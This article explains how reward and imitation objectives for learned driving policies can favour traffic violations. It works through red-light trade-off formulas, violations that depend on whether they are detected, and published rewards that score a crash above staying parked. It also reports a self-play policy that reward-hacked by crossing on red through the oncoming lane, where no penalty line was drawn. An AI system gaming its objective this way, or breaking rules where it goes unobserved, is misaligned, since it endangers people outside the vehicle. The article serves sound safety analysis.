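# Learned driving policies that optimise for the occupant: how reward design can lead autonomous vehicles to break traffic rules

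## How a driving policy gets its objective

An automated vehicle's driving policy is the function that turns sensor data into steering and speed. Programmers used to write it as a set of rules, but in a growing number of vehicles it is a trained neural network. Training repeatedly adjusts the network to improve a score, which is the policy's objective. If the score gives full weight to the passenger's travel time and comfort but little weight to traffic rules and harm to people outside the car, the policy can learn to break rules where that saves time, even if nobody intended it to.

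Self-driving systems first used hand-written rules, and most still relied on them in 2025, according to *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025). With an engineered rule, an inspector can point to the line of code that makes the car stop at a red light. When a learned policy stops, it does so because training favoured stopping. Tesla's *Article 39*, the company's safety case for European approval of its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system, describes a network that imitates good human driving, and lists the handling of traffic rules and signals among the "natural emergent properties" of that learning. That may well be accurate, and it means that anyone who wants to know why such a car obeys or breaks a rule has to ask how the developer trained it.

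### Copying drivers and learning by trial

One of the two main ways to train a driving policy is imitation learning, in which the policy learns to reproduce recorded human driving. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), an experiment in a widely used driving simulator, describes the simplest version, in which developers record an expert driving and then train a network to predict the expert's actions from what the expert observed. Given N pairs of an observation oᵢ and the expert's response yᵢ, the developer looks for the network settings that minimise the average gap between yᵢ and the policy's own output. This formula measures only how closely the policy matches the recorded driver and has no terms for time, law or injury.

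The known weakness of copying an expert is drift. The network learns only from situations the expert encountered, but when it drives, its small errors lead it into unfamiliar situations, where it makes larger errors. For example, a car slightly off the centre of its lane can end up off the road.

Reinforcement learning does not use an expert. The policy drives, usually in simulation, a formula scores each step, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Race to Recovery* (2026) is an example from simulated racing. Its reward function adds points for progress along the track's centreline, subtracts points for leaving the track, and includes little else. The policy discovered drifting, the controlled slide that is the fastest way through a corner on a slippery surface, although no one had prescribed a racing line or driving style. The researchers hoped for this on a closed track,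 but the same process on a city street would also find techniques that nobody had listed, and some of them might be illegal.

Most developers now combine the two. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, describe a two-stage pattern in which imitation builds basic competence and "post-training" then refines it. The refining signal can be a stronger model that acts as teacher, a set of comparisons between better and worse drives, or a reward. A variant leaves the network unchanged and adds a checker that picks the best of several proposed paths. Where the signal is a reward, training often also penalises the policy for moving too far from a reference version of itself. The objective of a finished policy can therefore include both the reward and a penalty that keeps the policy close to the imitated drivers' behaviour, so the reward alone may not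 describe the full objective. The order of training can also vary. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (2026) contrasts a single round of reinforcement learning after imitation with schemes that alternate the two, and proposes running them in parallel.

Companies describe a similar mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning. In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo reports using reinforcement learning in a simulator, where the driving software receives rewards or penalties for its actions, and having relied in the past on high-quality manual driving data. Tesla's release notes of June 2026, reproduced by the tracking site Tessie in *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026), mention an upgrade to the reinforcement learning stage of training. The chip maker NVIDIA used roughly 115,000 hours of driving video for its Alpamayo 2 Super driving model, according to its *LLM Info*, before the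 reinforcement learning described in its *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*. In *Raw2Drive*, Yang, Jia and colleagues call imitation the mainstream approach in both academia and industry.

In their statements, neither Waymo nor Tesla gives the terms of its reward or their weights. The formulas that can be inspected come from research papers and from NVIDIA. They are evidence of how people in the field write rewards, but not of what runs in a given robotaxi.

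### Reward and return

The score in reinforcement learning works at two levels. A reward function R gives a number to each step of driving. In the notation of Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, it takes the situation at that moment (sₜ), the action (aₜ) and the situation that follows (sₜ₊₁). The return G is the sum of those rewards over a whole drive τ:

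G(τ) = R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … up to the last step.

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average of G over the drives the policy might encounter. Many versions also apply a discount factor, which makes later rewards count less than earlier ones.

G is a sum, so points lost at one junction and points gained on the next stretch of road go into the same total, with no record of where they came from.

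Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort the usual terms in R into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Safety mostly means a penalty for a collision, sometimes with a further penalty for a short time-to-collision, the seconds left before impact if nobody changes course. Progress has many versions. Some researchers give a single reward on arrival, some reward distance or speed at every step, and some subtract a little for each moment that passes, which pushes the policy to finish as fast as it can. Comfort terms penalise hard acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) or sharp steering. There are fewer traffic-rule terms. They cover staying in the lane, keeping to the speed limit, leaving enough headway and, in special cases, giving way or turning from the correct lane.

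Most of the papers in that review simply add the terms up. Others multiply each by a weight first:

r = w₁ × safety + w₂ × progress + w₃ × comfort + w₄ × traffic rules.

Either way, breaking a rule reduces the policy's reward by an amount called the penalty weight. Abouelazm and colleagues found no paper that strictly enforced the speed limit; the rewards that dealt with speeding subtracted more the further the car went over. A policy trained this way can learn to speed whenever doing so gains more reward than the penalty takes away.

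One complete example is the starter reward that NVIDIA published in a 2026 tutorial for AlpaGym, its framework for reinforcement learning in simulation. The reward has four terms: progress, with a weight of +1; any collision, −10; leaving the road, −5; and distance from the recorded human drive, −0.01. If a policy runs a red light and hits nothing, the collision and off-road terms stay at zero and progress probably goes up. Only the last term could count against the policy, since the human in the recording presumably stopped, but its weight is a hundredth of the weight on progress, and its practical effect depends on the units. NVIDIA describes this as a practical first reward and tells developers to add terms for the failures they observe.

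### Whose interests the formula counts

A drive affects more people than the one who ordered it. Knox and colleagues give a long list of stakeholders, which boils down to five groups:

- the occupant, who wants to arrive soon, unhurt and without feeling sick;
- the operator, such as a taxi firm, which cares about trip times, fuel and wear, with the manufacturer close behind it;
- other road users, on foot, on bicycles and in other cars, who want not to be hit and also not to be cut off or held up;
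- residents along the route, who live with the traffic and its pollution;
- regulators, who want the law obeyed on behalf of everybody else.

These groups mostly share an interest in avoiding crashes, but their interests conflict over time and road space. When a car saves time by not giving way, somebody else loses that time.

A person's interest enters the formula if G changes when the drive turns out differently for that person and everything else stays the same. With the simplest collision penalty, a fixed number for any crash, G falls if the car hits a pedestrian. It falls by the same amount whether the crash is severe or a scrape at walking pace, a limitation that Abouelazm and colleagues point out. If the car forces a cyclist to brake and wait, G does not change unless the designer has included a term for headway or right of way. Comfort terms describe the ride inside the car. The industry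 standard that Abouelazm and colleagues cite defines comfort by the vibration that reaches the passenger's spine.

Here, an occupant-centred objective is a training objective that counts the occupant's time, comfort and safety more fully than the interests of people outside the vehicle. Objectives can be occupant-centred to different degrees. The term describes the formula, not the developer's motives, because an objective can become occupant-centred by omission. A developer who includes only progress and collisions, and stops once the car moves without crashing, has left out the waiting cyclist without ever deciding to. This omission is easy to make because a simulator can measure distance and collisions with almost no extra work, while a right-of-way term needs a model of who should have gone first. Published formulas tend to keep progress but often leave out some of the occupant's interests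 too, and Abouelazm and colleagues cite nine papers with no comfort term.

Imitation has a similar problem, but no list of terms to inspect. The network copies a driver who was also an occupant and wanted to reach a destination. If recorded drivers roll through stop signs when the road looks empty, the policy that matches them best will too. NVIDIA's researchers evidently saw this risk. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which describes an earlier model in the Alpamayo series, human annotators discard clips that show illegal or unsafe driving before labelling the rest. However, humans checked only about a tenth of the labelled data. In the later reinforcement learning stage, the part of the reward that scores the car's path covers closeness to the expert's path, collisions and jerk. It has no separate term for traffic law, so it encourages obeying the law only through closeness to the expert's path.

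### Four causes of a violation

Video of an automated car crossing a junction on red, or doing 60 in a 50 zone, does not show why the car broke the rule. At least four causes are possible, and changing the objective helps with only two of them.

A car may break a traffic rule because a designer chose that behaviour. In *Article 39*, Tesla openly asks European regulators to let its system exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to keep up with surrounding traffic. Whether to allow this is debatable (Tesla reports that in 98% of the high-speed cases it sampled, the car went no faster than the median vehicle around it), but such a setting is enough to explain why a car speeds, without a theory of machine learning.

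Or the policy may have learned the violation as a trade-off. In that case, it had the right information, no one asked it to break the rule, and breaking the rule raised its return because the progress it gained outweighed any penalty. This cause is the hardest to establish from outside, because doing so requires knowing the reward or at least observing the car many times in similar situations.

The vehicle may instead have misread the scene. The *Alpamayo-R1* paper warns that a model trained only by imitation may "hallucinate" factors that are not there, and a Waymo executive made a similar point about even the largest AI models in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). A car that mistakes a red light for green will cross it, however heavily its reward penalises running red lights. Finally, the mistake may be a remote operator's. Some driverless vehicles can ask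 a person at a distance for help in a confusing spot, and that person may wrongly answer that the way is clear.

The designer's choice and the learned trade-off, if they are faults, are faults in the system's objective. Misreadings and bad remote advice are failures of information, and they call for better sensors, models and procedures. The distinction is not always clear, because the objective also affects how a policy acts on uncertain information. For example, when a policy's estimate of whether a light is still amber is uncertain, how much uncertainty it tolerates before braking depends on how heavily training penalised wrong guesses and how much it rewarded not slowing down.

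A car's behaviour can also depend on software other than the policy. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws as a backstop. If the layer works as Waymo describes, the policy could have a worse objective than the car's behaviour suggests, and any violation on the road is one that both the policy and the layer failed to prevent.

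### Driver assistance and driverless vehicles

Who is responsible for a violation depends on whether the vehicle is driverless or has driver assistance, a distinction that has little to do with how capable the software is. With driver assistance, the system drives while a human supervises and remains responsible. In a driverless vehicle, nobody inside is responsible for driving. On the automation scale set by the engineering body SAE, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is Level 2, which is driver assistance, and Waymo's driverless robotaxis are Level 4.

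Tesla calls the automation level "fundamentally a delineation of responsibility", not a measure of ability. The car may steer, change lanes and handle junctions by itself, but the driver must watch the road and step in when needed. Waymo argues that a system matures only when it is "solely responsible for the driving task". These are the companies' own descriptions, and a court or legislature may divide responsibility differently. In practice, if a supervised car runs a red light, the person in the driver's seat can be held to account, but if no one is in that seat, the question of responsibility passes to the company.

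With driver assistance, the company writes the occupant-centred objective, but the supervising driver answers for violations, so the company may be less affected if it sets a penalty weight too low. The driver's interventions also make the violation record a less reliable measure of the policy's behaviour. A driver who brakes before the car runs a red light prevents a violation that the policy was about to commit, while the policy gets blamed for violations that a driver causes by pressing the accelerator.

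## When breaking a rule earns more reward

Suppose a car trained by reinforcement learning reaches a red light at a quiet junction. Its reward function subtracts a small amount for every second of travel, a fixed amount for each red light the car runs, and a large amount for a crash. The highest-scoring policy runs the light if the penalty for waiting is larger than the red-light penalty plus the crash penalty weighted by the added risk of a crash.

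Let c be the cost of one second of travel and t the number of seconds the car would save by not waiting. L is the penalty weight for running a red light. Crossing on red also carries a probability p of a crash, and H is the harm of that crash as the reward function counts it. Now compare two drives that are identical except at this junction. The drive that waits loses c·t. The drive that crosses loses L for certain and H with probability p, so on average it loses L + p·H. Every other reward appears in both drives and cancels out, so the policy with the highest expected return runs the light when

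c·t > L + p·H.

Nothing has to malfunction for this to happen, because enough saved seconds can pay for a violation.

As an example with invented numbers, let c be 0.05, so that a minute of travel loses 3 points, and let L be 1.6. Suppose one crossing in 200 ends in a crash (p = 0.005), and a crash does 30 points of harm to the occupant and 70 to other people. If the reward function counts only the occupant's harm, running the light loses an average of 1.6 + 0.005 × 30 = 1.75 points, the same as a 35-second wait. If it counts everyone's harm, the average loss is 1.6 + 0.005 × 100 = 2.1 points, the same as a 42-second wait.

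| Wait at the light | Cost of waiting | Only the occupant's harm counts (running costs 1.75) | Everyone's harm counts (running costs 2.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 1.5 | waits | waits |
| 40 seconds | 2.0 | runs the light | waits |
| 60 seconds | 3.0 | runs the light | runs the light |

At a 40-second light, the vehicle runs the red under the occupant-centred objective but not under the broader one, although both apply the same penalty for doing so. At a 60-second light, it runs the red under both.

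Counting other people therefore helps, but in this example it raises the threshold by only seven seconds, because the formula multiplies the harm by a small probability. If one crossing in 50 ended in a crash, the two thresholds would be 44 and 72 seconds, a difference of 28 seconds. On an empty road at night, where p is close to zero, both are 32 seconds, and only L keeps the car at the line. As a policy gets better at picking safe gaps in the cross traffic, p falls and the policy can gain more reward by running lights.

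Raising L makes the car wait longer before breaking a rule, but for any finite L there is some wait long enough that breaking the rule earns more reward. When everyone's harm counts, L has to be at least 2.5 for the car to wait through a 60-second light, and at least 5.5 for a two-minute light. A designer who knew the longest wait the car would ever face could set L high enough to cover it, but signals get stuck and level crossings stay closed. Constrained objectives and rulebooks avoid the problem by not letting saved time offset a violation at all.

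The condition describes the best possible policy for a given reward, which a trained network only approximates. The network may never have tried crossing on red during training, or a penalty for deviating from the drivers it imitates may prevent it from doing so. A real car also usually can't determine t in advance, so its decision has to depend on the expected remaining wait, regardless of how long it has already been at the line.

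Published reward functions contain similar trade-offs. Knox and colleagues transcribed a 2020 reward function by Wang, Wang and colleagues in which reaching the destination earns 100 points, a collision or running out of time loses 50, and running a red light loses 10. Any of these events ends the drive. A car that is stuck at a light and certain to miss its time limit therefore scores higher by running the light and losing 10 points than by waiting and losing 50.

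### Missed violations and late penalties

In the example, the car pays L every time it runs a light. Knox and colleagues considered how a reward function might represent obedience to the law, and one candidate was the penalties a car incurs for breaking it, such as fines, or time lost to police and courts. They pointed out that these come in different units and leave out the cost to everybody else. There is a further difficulty, which is that a car incurs such penalties only when somebody notices the violation. If that happens with probability q, the expected penalty shrinks from L to q·L, and the condition becomes

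c·t > q·L + p·H.

If one violation in four is detected (q = 0.25), the 35-second threshold drops to 11 seconds and the 42-second threshold to 18. To restore the original thresholds, the designer would have to multiply L by four, to 6.4. These figures keep the crash term at full weight, which assumes that crashes are always detected.

In simulation, q can be close to 1 because the simulator tracks the colour of every light. It is likely to be lower when developers train on real drives and rely on software to spot violations, or when L represents the fines a car would actually receive. The value of q can also vary between junctions. If enforcement cameras are visible and penalties arrive mostly at junctions that have them, the condition gives a separate threshold for each kind of junction, and the best-scoring policy waits at the lights with cameras and runs the others. To learn this, the policy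 only has to associate visible cameras with penalties. This behaviour is deduced from the formula and has not been drawn from tests of a trained car.

The timing of a penalty also matters, because a reward that arrives k steps later counts for only γᵏ of its value, where γ is the discount factor. Knox and colleagues note that the standard view is against discounting for tasks that end, such as a drive, but that nearly all the papers they studied discount anyway because it helps deep reinforcement learning work.

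How much discounting shrinks a late penalty depends on both γ and the length of a time step. A common combination in the sample is γ = 0.99 with 0.1-second steps. A penalty that arrives ten seconds late then keeps 37% of its weight, and one that arrives thirty seconds late keeps 5%. Another paper used γ = 0.99 with two-second steps, so a penalty thirty seconds late would keep 86%. A third paper used γ = 0.9 with 0.1-second steps, so a penalty would lose almost two-thirds of its weight within one second.

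Suppose the 0.05 is deducted for each second the car stands still at the red light, and γ is 0.99 per second. If the penalty L applies at the moment the car crosses, discounting makes the car accept longer waits, because the later seconds count for less. The thresholds rise from 35 and 42 seconds to about 43 and 54. Even an endless wait now loses no more than 0.05 ÷ 0.01 = 5 points, so a penalty above 5 could never be outweighed. This is the exception to the claim about finite penalties, but it requires a policy that gives very little weight to anything far ahead. If L instead applies a minute after crossing, perhaps because the software tallies violations at the end of the drive, it is worth only 0.88 points at the moment of decision, and the thresholds fall to about 23 and 32 seconds.

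A designer who discounts future rewards should therefore apply the penalty for a violation as early as possible. *CRAFT* (2026), a method for refining driving policies after their initial training, scores simulations of the next stretch of driving and applies its penalties at the first step of each simulation, where discounting does not reduce them.

### Simulated drivers with and without rules

Under the formula, cars should drive faster and less carefully if breaking rules carries no penalty. Talamini, Bartoli and colleagues (2020) tested roughly this in *On the Impact of the Rules on Autonomous Drive Learning*. They put 40 simulated cars on a small network of one-way roads, with a crossroads in the middle and four three-way junctions around it. All the cars shared one policy, and each run lasted 500 steps of 0.2 seconds.

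At each step, a car earned its speed as a fraction of top speed, minus a penalty for each rule it was breaking. There were three rules:

- slow down at junctions (to 10 or less, where top speed was 50);
- keep enough distance from the car ahead for the speed;
- return to the right-hand lane when it is free.

The penalty weight for each of the three rules was 0 in one condition and 1 in the other. A weight of 1 is severe because a car at top speed earns exactly 1 point per step, so a step that breaks one rule earns at most 0 points.

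Crashing carried no explicit penalty. A crashed car stopped and earned no reward while it stood still. After four seconds in total, it either disappeared from the simulation or started again, depending on the version of the experiment. The researchers trained each policy from scratch 20 times, with a discount factor of 0.999.

In both versions, the cars trained with rules drove more slowly and crashed less. Their speeds were also more alike, which Talamini and colleagues read as a kind of fairness between drivers. The cars trained without rules did not get the full benefit of ignoring the rules, because they crashed so often that the wrecks held up traffic.

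The researchers then varied the traffic from 10 to 80 cars. Without rules, the total number of collisions kept rising as they added cars. With rules, collisions stayed much lower, but beyond a certain density extra cars no longer increased the total distance travelled, because the network had become congested. Obeying the rules increased travel time, so a policy can gain by breaking them.

The experiment supports the general prediction but does not test the condition itself. It used only two weights, 0 and 1, so it cannot show where between them a policy would switch from breaking a rule to keeping it. The paper plots speeds and collisions but does not count violations, so it is unclear how often the cars trained with rules still broke them. The simulation also had no traffic lights. The researchers were not very concerned about the remaining violations. They describe the rules as guidelines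 and give the example of a car that has to overtake where the rules punish it, because overtaking is the only way to avoid a crash. The same flexibility would let a car overtake there to save time, if the reward for saving time exceeded the penalty.

### Reward functions that score a crash above staying parked

In 2021, Knox and colleagues asked whether published reward functions for driving made sensible trade-offs. They reviewed 19 papers and examined 10 closely, usually writing to the researchers for details. They could estimate the return of a whole drive for 9 of the 10; in the tenth, a crash seemed to be impossible. They then applied two tests that require only addition and no training run.

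The simpler test checks whether the reward function matches people's preferences. Practically everybody would rather a car stayed parked than drove well until it crashed halfway to its destination. The tester adds up the rewards in each case. If the drive that ends in a crash earns the higher total, the reward function is wrong, whatever algorithm later learns from it.

The reward function published in 2017 with the driving simulator CARLA gives 1 point per metre of progress. On the one-kilometre route that Knox and colleagues assume, a car that crashes halfway earns 500 points for distance and 3 for having picked up speed. It loses 2 points for leaving its lane and 0.00002 for total damage to the vehicle, so it scores about 501, while a parked car scores 0.

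Seven of the nine reward functions failed in this way, though one of them came from a racing video game, where crashing is less serious. A car trained with one of these functions would not necessarily seek out crashes. In the CARLA example, a completed drive earns 1,003 points, so the reward still favours finishing the route when the policy can do so. The wrong ranking matters when finishing looks unlikely, for instance because something is blocking the road.

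The other two reward functions ranked the drives correctly, and for them a second test asks how much risk they tolerate. This test adds a third drive, in which the car arrives safely. It then looks for the indifference point, the success rate at which setting off and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

where p is now the probability of arriving safely.

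One of the two reward functions came from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues on crossing junctions where the view is limited. It subtracts 0.01 for every 0.2 seconds, subtracts 10 for a collision and adds 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume that a crossing takes four seconds, so a successful one earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway through earns −10.1, and a car that stays put until the 20-second limit earns −1. Driving and staying put have the same expected reward when the probability of a successful crossing is 9.1 ÷ 10.9, or about 0.835. The reward function therefore favours driving as long as there are at least about five successful crossings for every crash. If each crossing is about 20 metres long, that is one crash every 110 metres.

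For comparison, the researchers estimated how far drunk 16–17-year-olds in the United States drive per collision, multiplying that age group's crash rate by 37 to account for the alcohol. All nine reward functions allowed more frequent crashes than that. The strictest allowed about one per kilometre, 2,000 times the estimated rate for the drunk teenagers. These figures depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, but the assumptions would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands to change the conclusion.

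Both tests apply to traffic rules as well as crashes. In the red-light example, 42 seconds is an indifference point. If everyone agrees that a car should wait at a 60-second light, a reward function that gives −3.0 for waiting and −2.1 for crossing fails the preference test.

The two tests are among eight checks. Failing any of the first four shows that the reward function is flawed, and failing any of the last four is a warning that it may be.

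| Check | What to look for | What Knox and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe reward shaping | Points for behaviour that the designer expects to help, such as staying centred in the lane, rather than for outcomes | 13 of 19 papers, with 2 more arguable |
| 2. Wrong preferences | A worse drive gets a higher return | 7 of 9 scored a crash above staying parked |
| 3. Wrong risk tolerance | The indifference point allows more risk than people would accept | All 9 |
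| 4. Learnable loopholes | A trained policy behaves badly in a way that the reward encourages | No blatant case; one racing policy clung to the centre of the track |
| 5. Missing attributes | The reward ignores an outcome that matters | No count; passenger experience is one example |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count; a collision term and a repair-cost term would overlap |
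| 7. Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusts the reward until the trained policy looks right | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits the full reward, discount factor, step length or conditions for ending a drive | 9 of 10 |

The fourth check covers what others call reward hacking, a term Knox and colleagues dislike because it implies the learner is at fault for correctly optimising a flawed reward function. They suggest confirming a loophole by changing a drive just enough to remove the bad behaviour, then comparing the returns of the two versions.

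The seventh check may matter most for rule-breaking. Suppose a designer trains a car in a simulated town where every red light lasts 30 seconds, and the designer raises L until the car stops running them. In the red-light example, an L of 1.6 is easily enough. The car runs red lights again only when it reaches a town where they last longer, and by then the designer has stopped adjusting L.

### Large penalties and cars that refuse to move

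Researchers kept collision penalties low because large ones can stop a policy from learning to drive. At the start of training, a policy crashes all the time. If each crash carries a large penalty, the policy can learn that staying still earns more reward than driving at its current skill. It then stops moving, gathers no more driving experience and never improves.

Large safety penalties can make a driving policy overly conservative. *DriveMind* (2025) describes this result for a reward design that also included positive terms. The paper also compares its own method with several older designs, including one that only penalises collisions. Policies trained on that reward converged on speeds near zero, but the reward gave nothing for progress, so the result can't be attributed to large penalties alone.

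Knox and colleagues accept that a policy can get stuck like this, but deny that a lenient reward function is the right answer. One alternative is to start with a policy that already drives reasonably well. They also argue that no fixed penalty suits the whole of training, because how large a penalty can be before the car stops moving depends on how well the car currently drives. The right value for an untrained policy is too low once that policy improves. But the reward function is supposed to define good driving, and that definition should not change with the driver's skill. They propose first setting the true penalty at a level that reflects the risk people would accept on real roads. Training would then start with a much smaller penalty and raise it in steps to the true value as the policy improves.

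They proposed this but did not test it. Their first suggestion looks easier to follow now than in 2021, since developers commonly train a policy by imitation before applying any reward.

The objection is also weaker for traffic rules than for crashes. A moving car always has some risk of crashing, so a huge crash penalty always discourages it from setting off. But a car can obey a red light by stopping, so a large L does not reduce its reward on the rest of the route. If the car cannot reliably detect the light's colour, however, a very large L would make it brake for lights that are probably green.

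### Reward functions since 2021

Later reward functions are better in some respects, but many would still fail the same tests. Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed the field in 2024 and found only one procedure for validating a reward function, the set of eight checks. They thought it impractical to apply by hand to something as complex as driving and called for an automatic method.

Some of the same researchers then designed their own reward in *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025). The paper starts from the case of a blocked car, for which the accumulated penalties for waiting can outweigh the penalty for ramming the obstacle. Its reward adds a risk term that penalises the car for getting too close to other vehicles, well before any collision. It also penalises faster crashes more heavily and does not penalise the car for running out of time.

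The risk term reduced collisions at simulated junctions without signals. In the lightest traffic tested, 42.5% of drives ended in a collision when the reward covered only rules, progress and how the drive ended, compared with 19.6% under the complete reward. In the heaviest traffic, the complete reward lowered the figure from 61.9% to 38.8%.

That design still treats breaking a rule as a penalty to be weighed against other penalties. The car loses 1 point for each step in which it breaks a rule, and 0.125 points for each step in which it stands still, because it is then as far as possible below its desired speed. One step of violation therefore carries the same penalty as eight steps of waiting. If crossing on red counted as a violation for ten steps, then, ignoring crash risk and discounting, the car would earn more reward by crossing than by waiting for more than eighty steps. The experiments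 had no traffic lights, so they could not test whether a policy learns to do this.

Other recent rewards show a similar mixture. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) varies the penalty for a collision by victim, which few earlier rewards did. It deducts 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, but arriving earns 25. A parked car earns nothing, so on these figures setting off scores better on average than staying parked if more than 37.5% of drives arrive safely, even if all the others hit a pedestrian. The paper uses this reward within a larger method for controlling risk, so its trained cars may be far more careful than the reward alone implies.

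In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), where copies of one policy drive all the simulated cars, each waypoint along the route earns 0.25 points. A collision at 10 metres per second loses at most 2 points, less than the 2.25 points earned by passing nine waypoints. This leniency is partly deliberate, because the researchers draw the collision penalty at random, sometimes close to zero, to simulate different kinds of driver. By contrast, *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) sets its collision penalty high enough to outweigh every other goal, even when the passenger has asked to go fast.

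All of these designs change the right-hand side of the condition, which is the penalty for a crash or a violation. A few others change the left-hand side by not penalising the car for waits that the law requires. One part of the reward in *CRAFT* penalises the car for moving where it has to stop, and penalises slowness only where the car should go and the way ahead is clear. An earlier reward, from Toromanoff and colleagues in 2020 and also transcribed by Knox and colleagues, gives the car points for matching a target speed that takes account of traffic lights. If the target at a red light is zero, the car loses no reward by waiting there.

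When c is zero, even a small L is enough to make the car wait, however long the light stays red. A bonus for every step without a collision, which *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists among the terms in use, also favours waiting, since a waiting car receives it too. But the designer has to identify the required waits in advance. A reward that exempts red lights but not pedestrian crossings still penalises the car for letting somebody cross.

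Some recent reward functions have no L to adjust. The one in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) has terms for progress, speed and lane position, and a final bonus or penalty for arriving, crashing or leaving the road. This may be harmless in a simulation without traffic lights. On a road with lights, L would be zero. At an empty junction, p would also be close to zero, so even a slight loss of reward from waiting would make crossing on red the higher-scoring choice.

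## Rules missing from the reward or from the test score

A heavy penalty keeps a policy from breaking a rule only if it applies to every way of breaking that rule. A designer can define a violation too narrowly, so that some versions of it go unpenalised, or leave the rule out of the reward altogether. Testing can miss both mistakes because the scores that researchers use to compare driving policies have similar gaps, and a policy that follows a rule can score lower than one that breaks it.

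### A stop line that covered only one lane

Researchers at the University of Tartu found both mistakes in policies they had trained as a step towards running one on a real car in their city. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes how they trained the policies by self-play, without human driving data. They followed the method of Gigaflow, Apple's simulator and training system, which Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) presented in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*.

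The Tartu researchers used a detailed map of their city with 436 km of lanes, from small residential streets to signalled junctions with up to 16 incoming lanes. Each training run put 32 vehicles, about a tenth of them parked, into a patch 200 metres square for 20 to 40 seconds. Pedestrians crossed the road on fixed paths. The traffic lights were off in half of the runs. In the rest, each light changed at random and stayed in one state for half a second to ten seconds.

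The reward had eight terms, and a step lasted a tenth of a second:

| What the car does | Reward | Weight C |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches a waypoint on its route | +0.25 | fixed |
| Hits another vehicle | −C × (1 + 0.1 × speed in m/s) | 0 to 1 |
| Hits the edge of the road | −C × (1 + 0.1 × speed in m/s) | 0 to 1 |
| Crosses a stop line while its light is red | −C | 0 to 1 |
| Accelerates, brakes or corners harder than 3 m/s² | −C per step | 0 to 0.01 |
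| Keeps near the centre of the lane | small gain per step, or a loss if it strays | 0.000025 to 0.0025 |
| Points along the lane | tiny gain per step, or a loss of up to C if it points the wrong way | 0.000025 to 0.025 |
| Moves forward at 2.5 m/s or more | up to +0.00025 per step | fixed |

Each car drew its own random reward weights and received them as inputs, so a single network learned many styles of driving. Cars with a very low weight on hitting the road edge hit it more often, but raising the weight above 0.25 made no difference. This fits the violation condition, since once the penalty exceeds the gain from a violation, a larger penalty doesn't prevent any more violations.

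The researchers tested their policies in the CARLA simulator with the penalty weights at their maximum, so the penalty for crossing a red stop line equalled the reward for four waypoints. The cars still committed many red-light violations. The researchers had trained two kinds of network, and they inspected 110 violations by the one based on a Transformer, the design behind most language models.

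About 84% of these violations came from a mismatch between two definitions of running a red light. In training, a car lost points if any part of it touched a stop line while the light was red. CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light turns red, which the training rule allowed. Most of the recorded violations happened this way, as the light changed from green through yellow to red.

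In the other 16%, or about 18 cases, the policy was reward hacking. The training simulator represented a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, but not across the oncoming lane. The car steered around the line through the oncoming lane and crossed the junction on red without a penalty.

The detour also lost the car some reward, because the reward included a term for pointing along the lane. At its maximum weight, this term takes off 0.025 points per step, or 0.25 points per second, if the simulator compares the car's heading with the direction of the oncoming lane. A two-second detour would then lose 0.5 points, compared with 1 point for crossing the line. The penalty for running a red light therefore led cars to run it on the wrong side of the road, which is more dangerous. A higher penalty would not have helped, since the cars were already avoiding it. The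 researchers suggest penalising the car for driving through the junction while the light is red, whichever lane it uses.

### Rules that the reward left out

The Tartu reward had no term for stop signs. The map stored stop signs and give-way signs as the same kind of line, and the researchers treated every such line as a give-way line because those are much more common in Tartu. They wanted the car to stop at one only if another vehicle was coming, so they did not penalise crossing it.

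CARLA does penalise cars that fail to stop at a stop sign, and the policy often failed to. The researchers watched 117 of these violations:

- in 62%, the junction was empty or the car had no need to interact with anyone there;
- in 24%, the car did stop to give way, but before or after the sign;
- in 14%, the car did not stop and created a dangerous situation.

Most of these violations endangered nobody, and the policy usually gave way when it needed to. But it seems to have been responding to other cars rather than to the sign. To check this, the researchers built 63 scenarios on the Tartu map in which two cars would collide if both kept their speed. One car was on a main road and the other on a side road behind a stop line. The cars never collided, but in 59% of the scenarios the car on the main road gave way despite having priority. The researchers then hid the stop lines from the policy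 and repeated the test. The outcome changed in only one scenario, in which the car on the side road had failed to give way when the line was visible but did so correctly when it was hidden.

The reward can explain this result, because the same policy drove both cars, both would lose points in a crash, and neither lost any by letting the wrong car go first. Any shared way of deciding who went first would avoid a crash, and the policy learned one that ignored the line. This works as long as the other driver does the same, but a human on the main road expects the side-road car to wait and may not brake if it pulls out. In CARLA, where other software drove the surrounding traffic, two of the policy's 15 collisions with vehicles happened because it did not give way at a four-way stop.

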